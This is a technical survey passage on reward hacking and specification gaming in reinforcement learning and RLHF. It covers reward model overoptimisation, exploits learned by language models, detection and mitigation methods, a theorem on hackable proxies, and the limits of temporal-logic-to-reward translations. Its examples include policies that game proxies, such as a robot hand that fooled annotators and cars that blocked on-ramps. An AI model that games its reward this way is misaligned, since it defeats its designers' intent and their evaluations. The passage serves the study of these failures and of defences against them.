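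Larger reward models held up better under optimization. With reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β shrank. In the example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size barely beat chance.

A KL divergence penalty, the standard precaution, did not improve the policy's gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

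The same formula can estimate how much fresh comparisons help. Suppose engineers split training into $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, a single run to $d = 4$ gains 1.23, but four rounds of length 1 gain 4.00. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. If the estimate is even roughly right, collecting comparisons throughout training helps far more than penalising distance.

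Because the gold model defines true quality, the experiment leaves out human error. It could not produce a case like the robot hand that fooled annotators by only appearing to grasp an object.

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they are still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

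### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how quality depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument treats training as choosing the best of a set of random responses. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, and they provide no information about any others. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $n$ random responses beats the average by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. Limiting the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to $K$ also limits its improvement, to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ therefore brings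 no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the peak gold score on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model, but returns diminish steeply either way. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 pairs to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

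The rule still held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, and did not train a policy or use human labels.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing, using reward models fitted to human preferences. The counselling reward model was fitted to clinical psychologists' judgements, and the writing one to people's preferences between stories. They estimated true quality with an external benchmark for each task. On both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing.

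The exploits were mostly stylistic. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An annotator comparing two replies would have no reason to object to one that begins with "Okay", because a single such reply is harmless. The problem is visible only across many replies, which the reward model never scored together.

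The researchers then tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones. Each new pair set a clean response against one showing a known exploit. They retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so test accuracy did not show how easily a policy could game either model.

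This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that fresh comparisons fix exploits. The researchers corrected the reward model once, before training, whereas Christiano and colleagues updated theirs throughout. The extra pairs also came from an automatic rule based on known exploits and the old reward model's scores, and no psychologist compared the new responses.

### Spotting gamed responses as outliers

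*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a method that tries to detect gaming from inside the reward model. InfoRM compresses each response into an internal representation that should keep whatever predicts the annotators' choices and discard the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, gamed responses, as identified by GPT-4, lay far from the original policy's responses in this representation. A statistical test flags any response whose distance would be expected less than 1% of the time among the original responses. If the share of flagged responses climbs, engineers can stop training or subtract a distance penalty from the reward.

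The test measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. A policy that found a better way to answer would also move away from its starting point. The test might also miss a reply that opens with "Okay" because such a reply is so ordinary.

InfoRM also did badly in a trial by other researchers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model on mathematics, measuring true quality by the share of correct final answers. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0% on two benchmarks that matched the training data, and from 80.0% to 49.9% on five that did not. With an ordinary reward model, accuracy after training was 67.8% and 83.1%. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and apparently left out InfoRM's distance penalty, so the trial may understate the full system's performance. Still, it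 shows that a reward model built to resist gaming can be gamed more severely than an ordinary one.

### Removing misleading features

The rival method, CausalRM, splits the internal representation in two and computes the reward from only one half. The other half is meant to absorb irrelevant features such as length. During training, a second network is trained to predict the annotators' choices from that other half, and the system removes whatever information makes those predictions accurate. In the mathematics trial, CausalRM reached 74.0% and 89.6%.

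Yang and colleagues also planted an exploit by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones, so that the phrase predicted the label without improving the answer. They tested each reward model on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. On data like that used in training, an ordinary reward model's accuracy dropped by 11.4 percentage points, while CausalRM's dropped by 1.7. This is good evidence that CausalRM resists one fixed phrase, but continued training of a policy against it may uncover a weakness that the researchers did not think to plant.

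In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from non-negative features and weights, most of which they push towards zero. Their model is Bayesian, meaning that it treats both as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers. They tested it on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

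Accuracy improved much less. The ordinary model picked the better response in only 33.6% of these pairs, and the Bayesian model improved on that by 2.7 percentage points. Both did worse than random guessing, so length was not the only cause of their errors.

Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of responses from a language model before and after training with a Bayesian reward model. In the experts' combined verdicts, the trained version won 51% of the comparisons, tied 18% and lost 31%. This suggests that training helped, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian design was responsible, because the experts did not see responses from a model trained with an ordinary reward model. Duan and colleagues leave to future work long conversations and tool use, where gaming may take more varied forms.

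### Penalties that evolve during training

Baldo and colleagues accept that the reward model will have flaws and try to catch the exploits as they appear. Every five training steps, their system, Dynalize, gives a large language model 32 recent responses with their scores. This model looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty, in plain words. A smaller model checks every later response against the current list, and each match costs the policy 0.5 points:

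$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

| Task | Reward used in training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
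| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. With a different grader, Kimi-K3, the gap at step 200 was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54. Dynalize also did better than the reward model alone when the policy trained on whole conversations instead of single replies.

Quality still declined after its peak on both tasks, but more slowly. Dynalize can't penalize an exploit until it has appeared in several responses, and the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew as it had without penalties until the system added one that named the habit. Checking every response also takes extra computation, and a policy might learn to get past the checking model too. Each penalty is a yes-or-no test for a described behaviour, so it is more like a clause in a formula than a human comparison,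 and like a clause, it covers only what its author has described.

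## The case that any imperfect reward can be gamed

Some researchers think the choice between writing a reward and learning one matters less than the gap between the reward and the intent. They argue that an optimiser can exploit this gap whether it comes from what a formula leaves out or from what a reward model failed to learn from its comparisons. The best-known argument for this view is a theorem that Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

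### What an unhackable proxy would be

The theorem compares two reward functions: a proxy, which the agent trains on, and a true reward, which reflects everything the designer wants. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

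Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy can give equal returns to policies that differ in ways that matter to the designer.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. A plan that scores higher than another on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

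The first proxy also ranks a worse policy above a better one once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

### Why linearity leaves so little room

The theorem assumes a finite MDP with at least two actions, in which the agent can reach every state. It covers all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. On this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

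The result still holds if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones. More generally, it holds for any set that contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

The proof depends on visit counts. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

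$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is linear in those coordinates, so points with the same return lie on a flat surface, and the return rises on one side of it. A second reward has its own flat surfaces. If the two surfaces through a point differ, they cross there, and in one of the wedges between them the first return is higher and the second lower than at the point. The available policies fill a small region around the point, so some of them lie in that wedge. To rule out such policies, the surfaces must coincide and both returns must rise on the same side. Because both returns are linear, the two rewards then rank all policies the same way.

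*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem differently and proves a counterpart for simulators. If an inaccurate simulator changes the ranking of policies, some policy will score higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, even when the reward is correct.

### How the theorem reaches a formula

The theorem concerns rewards given at each step, but a formula is true or false of a whole run. The satisfaction probability connects them because it equals the expected reward when a run gets 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, as in the warehouse robot example. For finite runs, *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) reduces satisfying the formula to reaching an accepting state of the product MDP, where the automaton has accepted the run as satisfying the formula.

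Now set a deadline of $N$ steps, add a step counter to the state, and pay a reward of 1 at step $N$ if the automaton is in an accepting state. The expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \gamma^N \times P(\pi \text{ satisfies the formula})$$

The factor $\gamma^N$ is the same for every policy, so this return ranks policies exactly as satisfaction probability does. It is also an ordinary expected return on a finite MDP, so the theorem applies. The designer's intent must be a reward on the same states, so the state has to record anything the designer cares about, such as whether the coffee has spilled.

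The theorem is harder to apply to formulas without a deadline. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues proved that LTL and reward machines can each express some ranking of policies that the other cannot. Some LTL objectives therefore have no equivalent reward machine, so the argument above doesn't cover them.

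A temporal-logic formula with a deadline can be gamed unless the probability of satisfying it ranks all policies in the same order as the designer would. Omitting a requirement makes the rankings differ if it changes the order of even two policies. This doesn't apply to formulas that every policy is equally likely to satisfy.

### A faster robot that spills the coffee

Suppose the coffee robot has a deadline, and its formula contains nothing about spills. At its first step it commits to staying put, walking or running. Walking sometimes misses the deadline, while running is quicker but often spills the coffee. Let the true value be the probability of satisfying the formula minus 0.5 times the probability of a spill.

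| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Chance of a spill | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Run | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Training on the formula favours running, which raises satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the true value from 0.90 to 0.75.

If the designer lowers the weight on spills to 0.1, running has a true value of 0.91 and is the best choice on both measures. But the formula is still hackable. A robot that runs with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put satisfies the formula with probability 0.9025 and spills with probability 0.38, for a true value of 0.8645. It does better than walking on the formula but has a lower true value. Such a mixture exists for any positive weight on spills, because the probability of running can be set so that satisfaction is barely above 0.90, and the spills then bring the true value below that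 of walking.

### Bad pairs and bad outcomes

With the weight at 0.1, the bad pair doesn't harm the final result, because training that finds the highest reward produces a robot that always runs, which is also what the designer would choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that one can't tell from a hackable pair whether the trained policy will be beneficial or detrimental. The definition even counts reversals that nobody would worry about, so a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change.

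*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reward hacking is "a structural inevitability" whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The argument adapts a result from economics, in which workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easiest to measure. Such a shift can still leave the designer better off. At a weight of 0.1, the running robot neglects spills but delivers more value than the walking one.

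Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies by blending that reward with a second random one in varying proportions, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable under the theorem, so hackability alone is a poor predictor of a fall. The 19.3% rate is weak evidence of how often this happens with proxies in real use, because designers don't choose rewards at random.

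Visit counts also explain when the fall occurs. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training first moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise. When training reaches a face, it must slide along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward, though this is less likely at smaller angles. Given an upper limit on the angle, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point that provably avoids the fall. The method worked in all their tests, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

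The theorem doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong proxy from a badly wrong one, so it doesn't rank formulas against reward models. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same definition to language models, and Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable. To choose between the methods, a designer would need to know how far each reward departs from the intent in the situations the agent reaches during training.

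Restricting the policies can also remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward can be paired with a second, non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If the coffee robot can only stay, walk or run, with no mixing, the formula is unhackable at a weight of 0.1. It remains unhackable at 0.125, even though the designer now values walking and running equally and the formula scores them differently.

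*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises a repaired proxy. It guarantees that the optimised policy doesn't beat the reference on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. This is much weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it is closer to what a designer needs to know before replacing one policy with another.

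### Written and learned proxies under one definition

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider the 2022 criterion too restrictive and propose another in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before preference training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If walking is the base policy for the coffee robot, running is hacking when spills are weighted 0.5 but not when they are weighted 0.1.

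This definition covers both written and learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues tested hand-written proxies in four environments and, in a fifth, used a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one. Their remedy penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy. Most versions compare the situations the two policies reach, not just the actions they choose.

| Environment | Source of proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | With best penalty |
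|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Written | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | Written | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | Written | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | Written | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
| Language model | Learned | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In traffic control, the proxy reward was average speed and the true objective was a short total commute. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

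Optimising the proxy alone reduced true reward in every environment, which supports the view that both kinds of reward can be gamed. But we can't tell from the table which kind is worse, because the rows use different units, several of the environments were already known examples of reward hacking, and none of the proxies was a temporal-logic formula. The last column is also optimistic because it uses the best penalty strength, which a designer would have trouble finding without measuring true reward.

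Correlation with the true reward also offers limited protection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the proxy and true rewards can differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits. The walking robot never spills, so the formula's reward and the true reward agree on everything it does and disagree only when it starts to run.

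### A cleaning robot with a rug

Constraints are another common remedy, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that they only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Osei's *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows both the benefit and the difficulty in an experiment on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, and the true objective is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

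Osei first compared two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while an honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches. These averages form a hackable pair because the policy with the higher proxy score delivered less, though the proxy scores differ by only 0.1.

Osei then trained two agents on the same fixed layout. One received the sensor's reward, with shaping rewards to guide exploration. The other also received a penalty of 2 for each patch covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end.

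| Final policy | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty matches the gap exactly. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered, so

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{number of penalties}$$

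A hard limit of $K$ penalties per episode would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the sensor gain by at most $K$. Osei didn't train an agent under such a limit.

Osei's description of the results conflicts with the reported numbers in two places. The constrained agent incurred one penalty without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying dirt, although Osei writes that it had stopped abandoning dirt. The other agent's score of 23 implies that three patches disappeared from the sensor's view, but Osei lists only two.

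The penalty may not fully explain the constrained agent's better performance either. That agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and true performance fell back towards the unconstrained agent's level.

A temporal-logic formula built on the same sensor would have the same loophole as the original reward, which was neither a formula nor a learned model. Covering every patch of dirt would satisfy "eventually no cell looks dirty". Adding "never cover dirt" would forbid this, much as the penalty discouraged it, but a designer would have to know about the rugs to write either the rule or the penalty.

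## Whether the highest-reward policy satisfies the formula

When a task has a deadline, a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise matches the formula exactly. Many tasks have no deadline, though. A patrol robot, for example, should keep returning to the office for as long as it operates, so there is no last step at which a program could check the whole run and assign the reward. The program has to give rewards during the run instead, and a policy that violates the formula can then collect more reward than one that satisfies it.

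### From an endless run to a reward

The patrol robot must also stay off the plants, so its formula is

$$G\,F\,\textit{office} \;\wedge\; G(\neg \textit{plant})$$

"Always eventually *office*" means that, at every step, the robot will visit the office again later. An automaton with two states can track the formula. It starts in *safe* and moves permanently to *trap* if the robot steps on a plant. An automaton for finite runs accepts a run that ends in the right state. An endless run has no final state, so the designer marks some transitions as accepting, in this case the one the automaton takes from *safe* when the robot is at the office. The automaton accepts a run if it takes an accepting transition infinitely often, which is called the Büchi condition.

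A deterministic automaton with this rule can't express every formula. It fails on F G *clean* ("eventually the office stays clean") because it would have to identify which mess is the last one. A Rabin automaton can express this formula. It has one or more pairs of sets, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often.

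Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned these pairs into rewards. They combined the automaton with the environment in a product MDP, gave a positive reward in good states and a penalty in bad ones, and trained a separate policy for each pair. They stated a theorem that if some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the reward will find such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

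*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that the highest-reward policy can be less likely to satisfy the formula than another policy. Total reward depends on how often good transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they keep occurring forever. For example, a cautious policy might take a good transition every tenth step in every run, while a reckless one takes a good transition at every step in half of its runs and none in the rest. If each good transition gives a reward of 1, the cautious policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 but averages only 0.1 reward per step. The reckless policy averages 0.5, although it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.5. The reckless policy also earns more discounted reward when the discount factor is close to 1.

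### A robot that rejects a good parking space

Hahn and colleagues gave two counterexamples. One is a two-by-two grid in which the robot starts in the top left cell. It must eventually rest for good in either the cell to the east or the cell to the south, and it must never enter the opposite corner:

$$(F\,G\,\textit{east} \;\vee\; F\,G\,\textit{south}) \;\wedge\; G(\neg \textit{corner})$$

At each step the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves horizontally with probability $p$ and vertically with probability $1-p$. If the robot goes once and then rests wherever it lands, it satisfies the formula every time.

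The Rabin automaton has one pair for resting in the east and another for resting in the south, and Sadigh and colleagues' method trains on one pair at a time. Under the reward for the east, resting in the south is worthless, so a robot that lands there goes again. It returns to the start with probability $1-p$ and enters the forbidden corner with probability $p$. If $x$ is its chance of settling in the east, then

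$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

The same reasoning for the south gives $1/(1+p)$. At $p = 0.5$, both equal 2/3. Whichever pair the designer chooses, the trained robot ends up in the forbidden corner in a third of its runs, even though some policy never goes there. A larger penalty doesn't help, because resting in the south also counts as a failure under the reward for the east.

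### A robot that takes a risk for more frequent reward

The other counterexample uses the patrol formula, with coloured cells instead of an office and plants. At the start, the robot chooses between a safe action, which lets it satisfy the formula with probability 1, and a risky one, which succeeds with probability $p$. If every accepting transition earns the same positive reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action whenever $p$ exceeds 1/2.

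A simple version shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose the safe route passes through the office every second step, for an average reward of 1/2. The risky route leads with probability $p$ to a spot inside the office where the robot can stay and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Otherwise, the robot has to cross a plant and earns nothing from then on. The risky route's average reward is therefore $p$. At $p = 0.6$, taking the risk raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.6.

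The scheme imposes no penalty here because the automaton's bad set is empty. A designer could add a penalty by hand, but the right size depends on $p$, which is unknown. In the simple version, a penalty of 10 for every step after a violation only raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.95.

In both counterexamples, the agent earns more reward by violating the formula than by satisfying it, which counts as specification gaming. The cause is a faulty translation of the formulas into rewards. The formulas express exactly what the designer wants, and a better translation fixes both cases without changing the formulas.

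### Paying once instead of counting visits

To fix this, Hahn and colleagues first switch to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has no bad set. At one point in the run it can guess about the future, and after that it behaves deterministically. The agent chooses when to guess and what to guess, as if it had an extra action. On the two-by-two grid, the robot no longer has to choose in advance where to stay. It can go once, see that it has landed in the south, and then commit to staying there.

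The repair also makes the run end with a small probability $1-\zeta$ after each accepting transition, and the agent earns a reward only when the run ends this way. A run that takes $k$ accepting transitions earns the reward with probability $1-\zeta^k$, and a run that takes infinitely many earns it with probability 1. A robot that visits the office every tenth step is therefore as certain to earn the reward as one that visits at every step, so the frequency of visits no longer matters.

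A run that collects many tickets and then stops may still win, however. Let $a$ be a policy's satisfaction probability and $f$ the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its permanent behaviour. Hahn and colleagues prove that

$$a \;\le\; P(\text{win}) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta) f$$

The error shrinks as ζ approaches 1. If $(1-\zeta)f$ is smaller for every policy than the gap between the best and next-best policies' satisfaction probabilities, the policy most likely to win is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For example, if $f$ is at most 20 and the gap is 0.05, any ζ above 0.9975 guarantees this. But $f$ and the gap both depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

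Consider three routes. One has 20 accepting transitions and then a dead end with no more, so it never satisfies the formula. Another always satisfies it, and the last satisfies it 80% of the time and otherwise takes no accepting transitions. Their chances of winning are:

| ζ | Dead end | Always satisfies | Satisfies 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.878 | 1 | 0.8 |
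| 0.99 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the dead end and the 80% route are the only options, the agent wins more often by taking the dead end whenever ζ is below about 0.92. An agent trained with ζ = 0.9 would choose this route even though it never satisfies the formula, which is specification gaming caused by a badly set parameter. If there is also a route that always satisfies the formula, that route has the highest chance of winning at every ζ, but with a low ζ its advantage over the other routes may be too small for the agent to learn.

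Hahn and colleagues saw this in a test environment called "deferred". One action leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, and the other leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a place where they continue forever. They trained with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. When ζ was too low, the learned values of the two actions were indistinguishable, so the software chose between them at random and the satisfaction probability was 0.5. As ζ rose, that probability jumped to 1. The reward always ranked the right action higher, so the failure at low ζ was one of learning rather than gaming.

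Raising ζ delays the reward. At ζ = 0.9975, the agent needs 400 accepting transitions on average to receive it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that this requires long training episodes, and they propose a version that gives reward earlier. It is equivalent to a discounted reward in which the discount applies only at accepting transitions. Instead of giving a single reward at random, the designer can give $1-\zeta$ at every accepting transition and multiply all later rewards by ζ. A run with $k$ accepting transitions still receives $1-\zeta^k$ in total, but the rewards begin at the first accepting transition.

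*Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a later version of the software, which includes several published reward schemes. According to the paper, one of them may produce sub-optimal policies, and the rest guarantee maximal satisfaction probability. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) write in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that, as far as they know, all earlier learning methods for such formulas may miss the optimal policy unless the designer knows some parameter that is generally unknown. Both statements can be true, because a scheme can be correct above a threshold that nobody can calculate.

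### What discounted and memoryless rewards cannot express

Ordinary discounting can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula, even one as simple as F *goal*. Suppose the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal, which is worth $\gamma^k$ at the start if it takes $k$ steps. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails for good, while a safe route always reaches it in ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut is worth 0.72 and the safe route 0.35. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route is worth more, at 0.90 to the shortcut's 0.79, but the shortcut is worth more again if the safe route takes 24 steps or more.

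An agent that takes the shortcut is gaming the reward, and redesigning the reward can't prevent this in general. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that turns a formula into a reward whose optimal policies all maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. They prove that no such translation exists from LTL to discounted reward machines.

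Average reward per step avoids the preference for speed, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. If it visits once and then stays put forever, its average reward is the same as if it had never visited. A memoryless reward, which depends only on the current transition, therefore can't separate success from failure, even if the designer knows every transition probability. This is a fault in translating the formula into a reward, and an agent could fail the task without earning any more than one that succeeds.

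A reward machine solves the problem by counting visits. It has one state for no visits, one for a single visit and one for more, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only in the single-visit state. A car that visits exactly once averages 1, and any other car averages 0. Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, and that a policy that is optimal for its average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

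Their machines have to read the environment's states as well as the propositions, though. Alur and colleagues had already proved that machines that read only propositions cannot preserve optimality for all LTL formulas under average reward. A designer therefore can't always write one machine in terms of *coffee* and *office* and reuse it unchanged in another building.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study tasks that never end and restrict the formulas instead. They consider only absolute liveness formulas, such as "keep returning to the office", which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, and only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can always recover from a mistake, so it doesn't have to trade frequent visits against the risk of permanent failure. They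 prove that their method converges to an optimal policy.

Absolute liveness formulas cannot express safety requirements such as G(¬*plant*), which a single step can violate. A designer can turn any formula φ into an absolute liveness formula by writing F φ instead, but this changes its meaning. "Never step on a plant" becomes "eventually stop stepping on plants", and the robot may break several before it complies.

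### What an agent can learn from finite experience

Even a perfect translation is no use if the agent can't find the best policy. The usual standard for this is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the designer chooses a margin and a confidence level. The algorithm must then produce, with that confidence, a policy within that margin of the best one. The number of samples it needs can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

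*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Avoid plants for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always avoid plants" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

Their argument uses two environments that look alike. The agent has two actions, and each usually leaves it where it is. With a small probability $p$, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the environments differ only in which is which. Until the agent sees one of these rare events, it can only guess. To limit the chance of a bad policy to δ, it needs at least

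$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if $p = 0.1$, about 1,600 if $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The designer doesn't know $p$, so no fixed number is enough. In experiments with several published algorithms, including those of Sadigh and Hahn, the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as $p$ fell.

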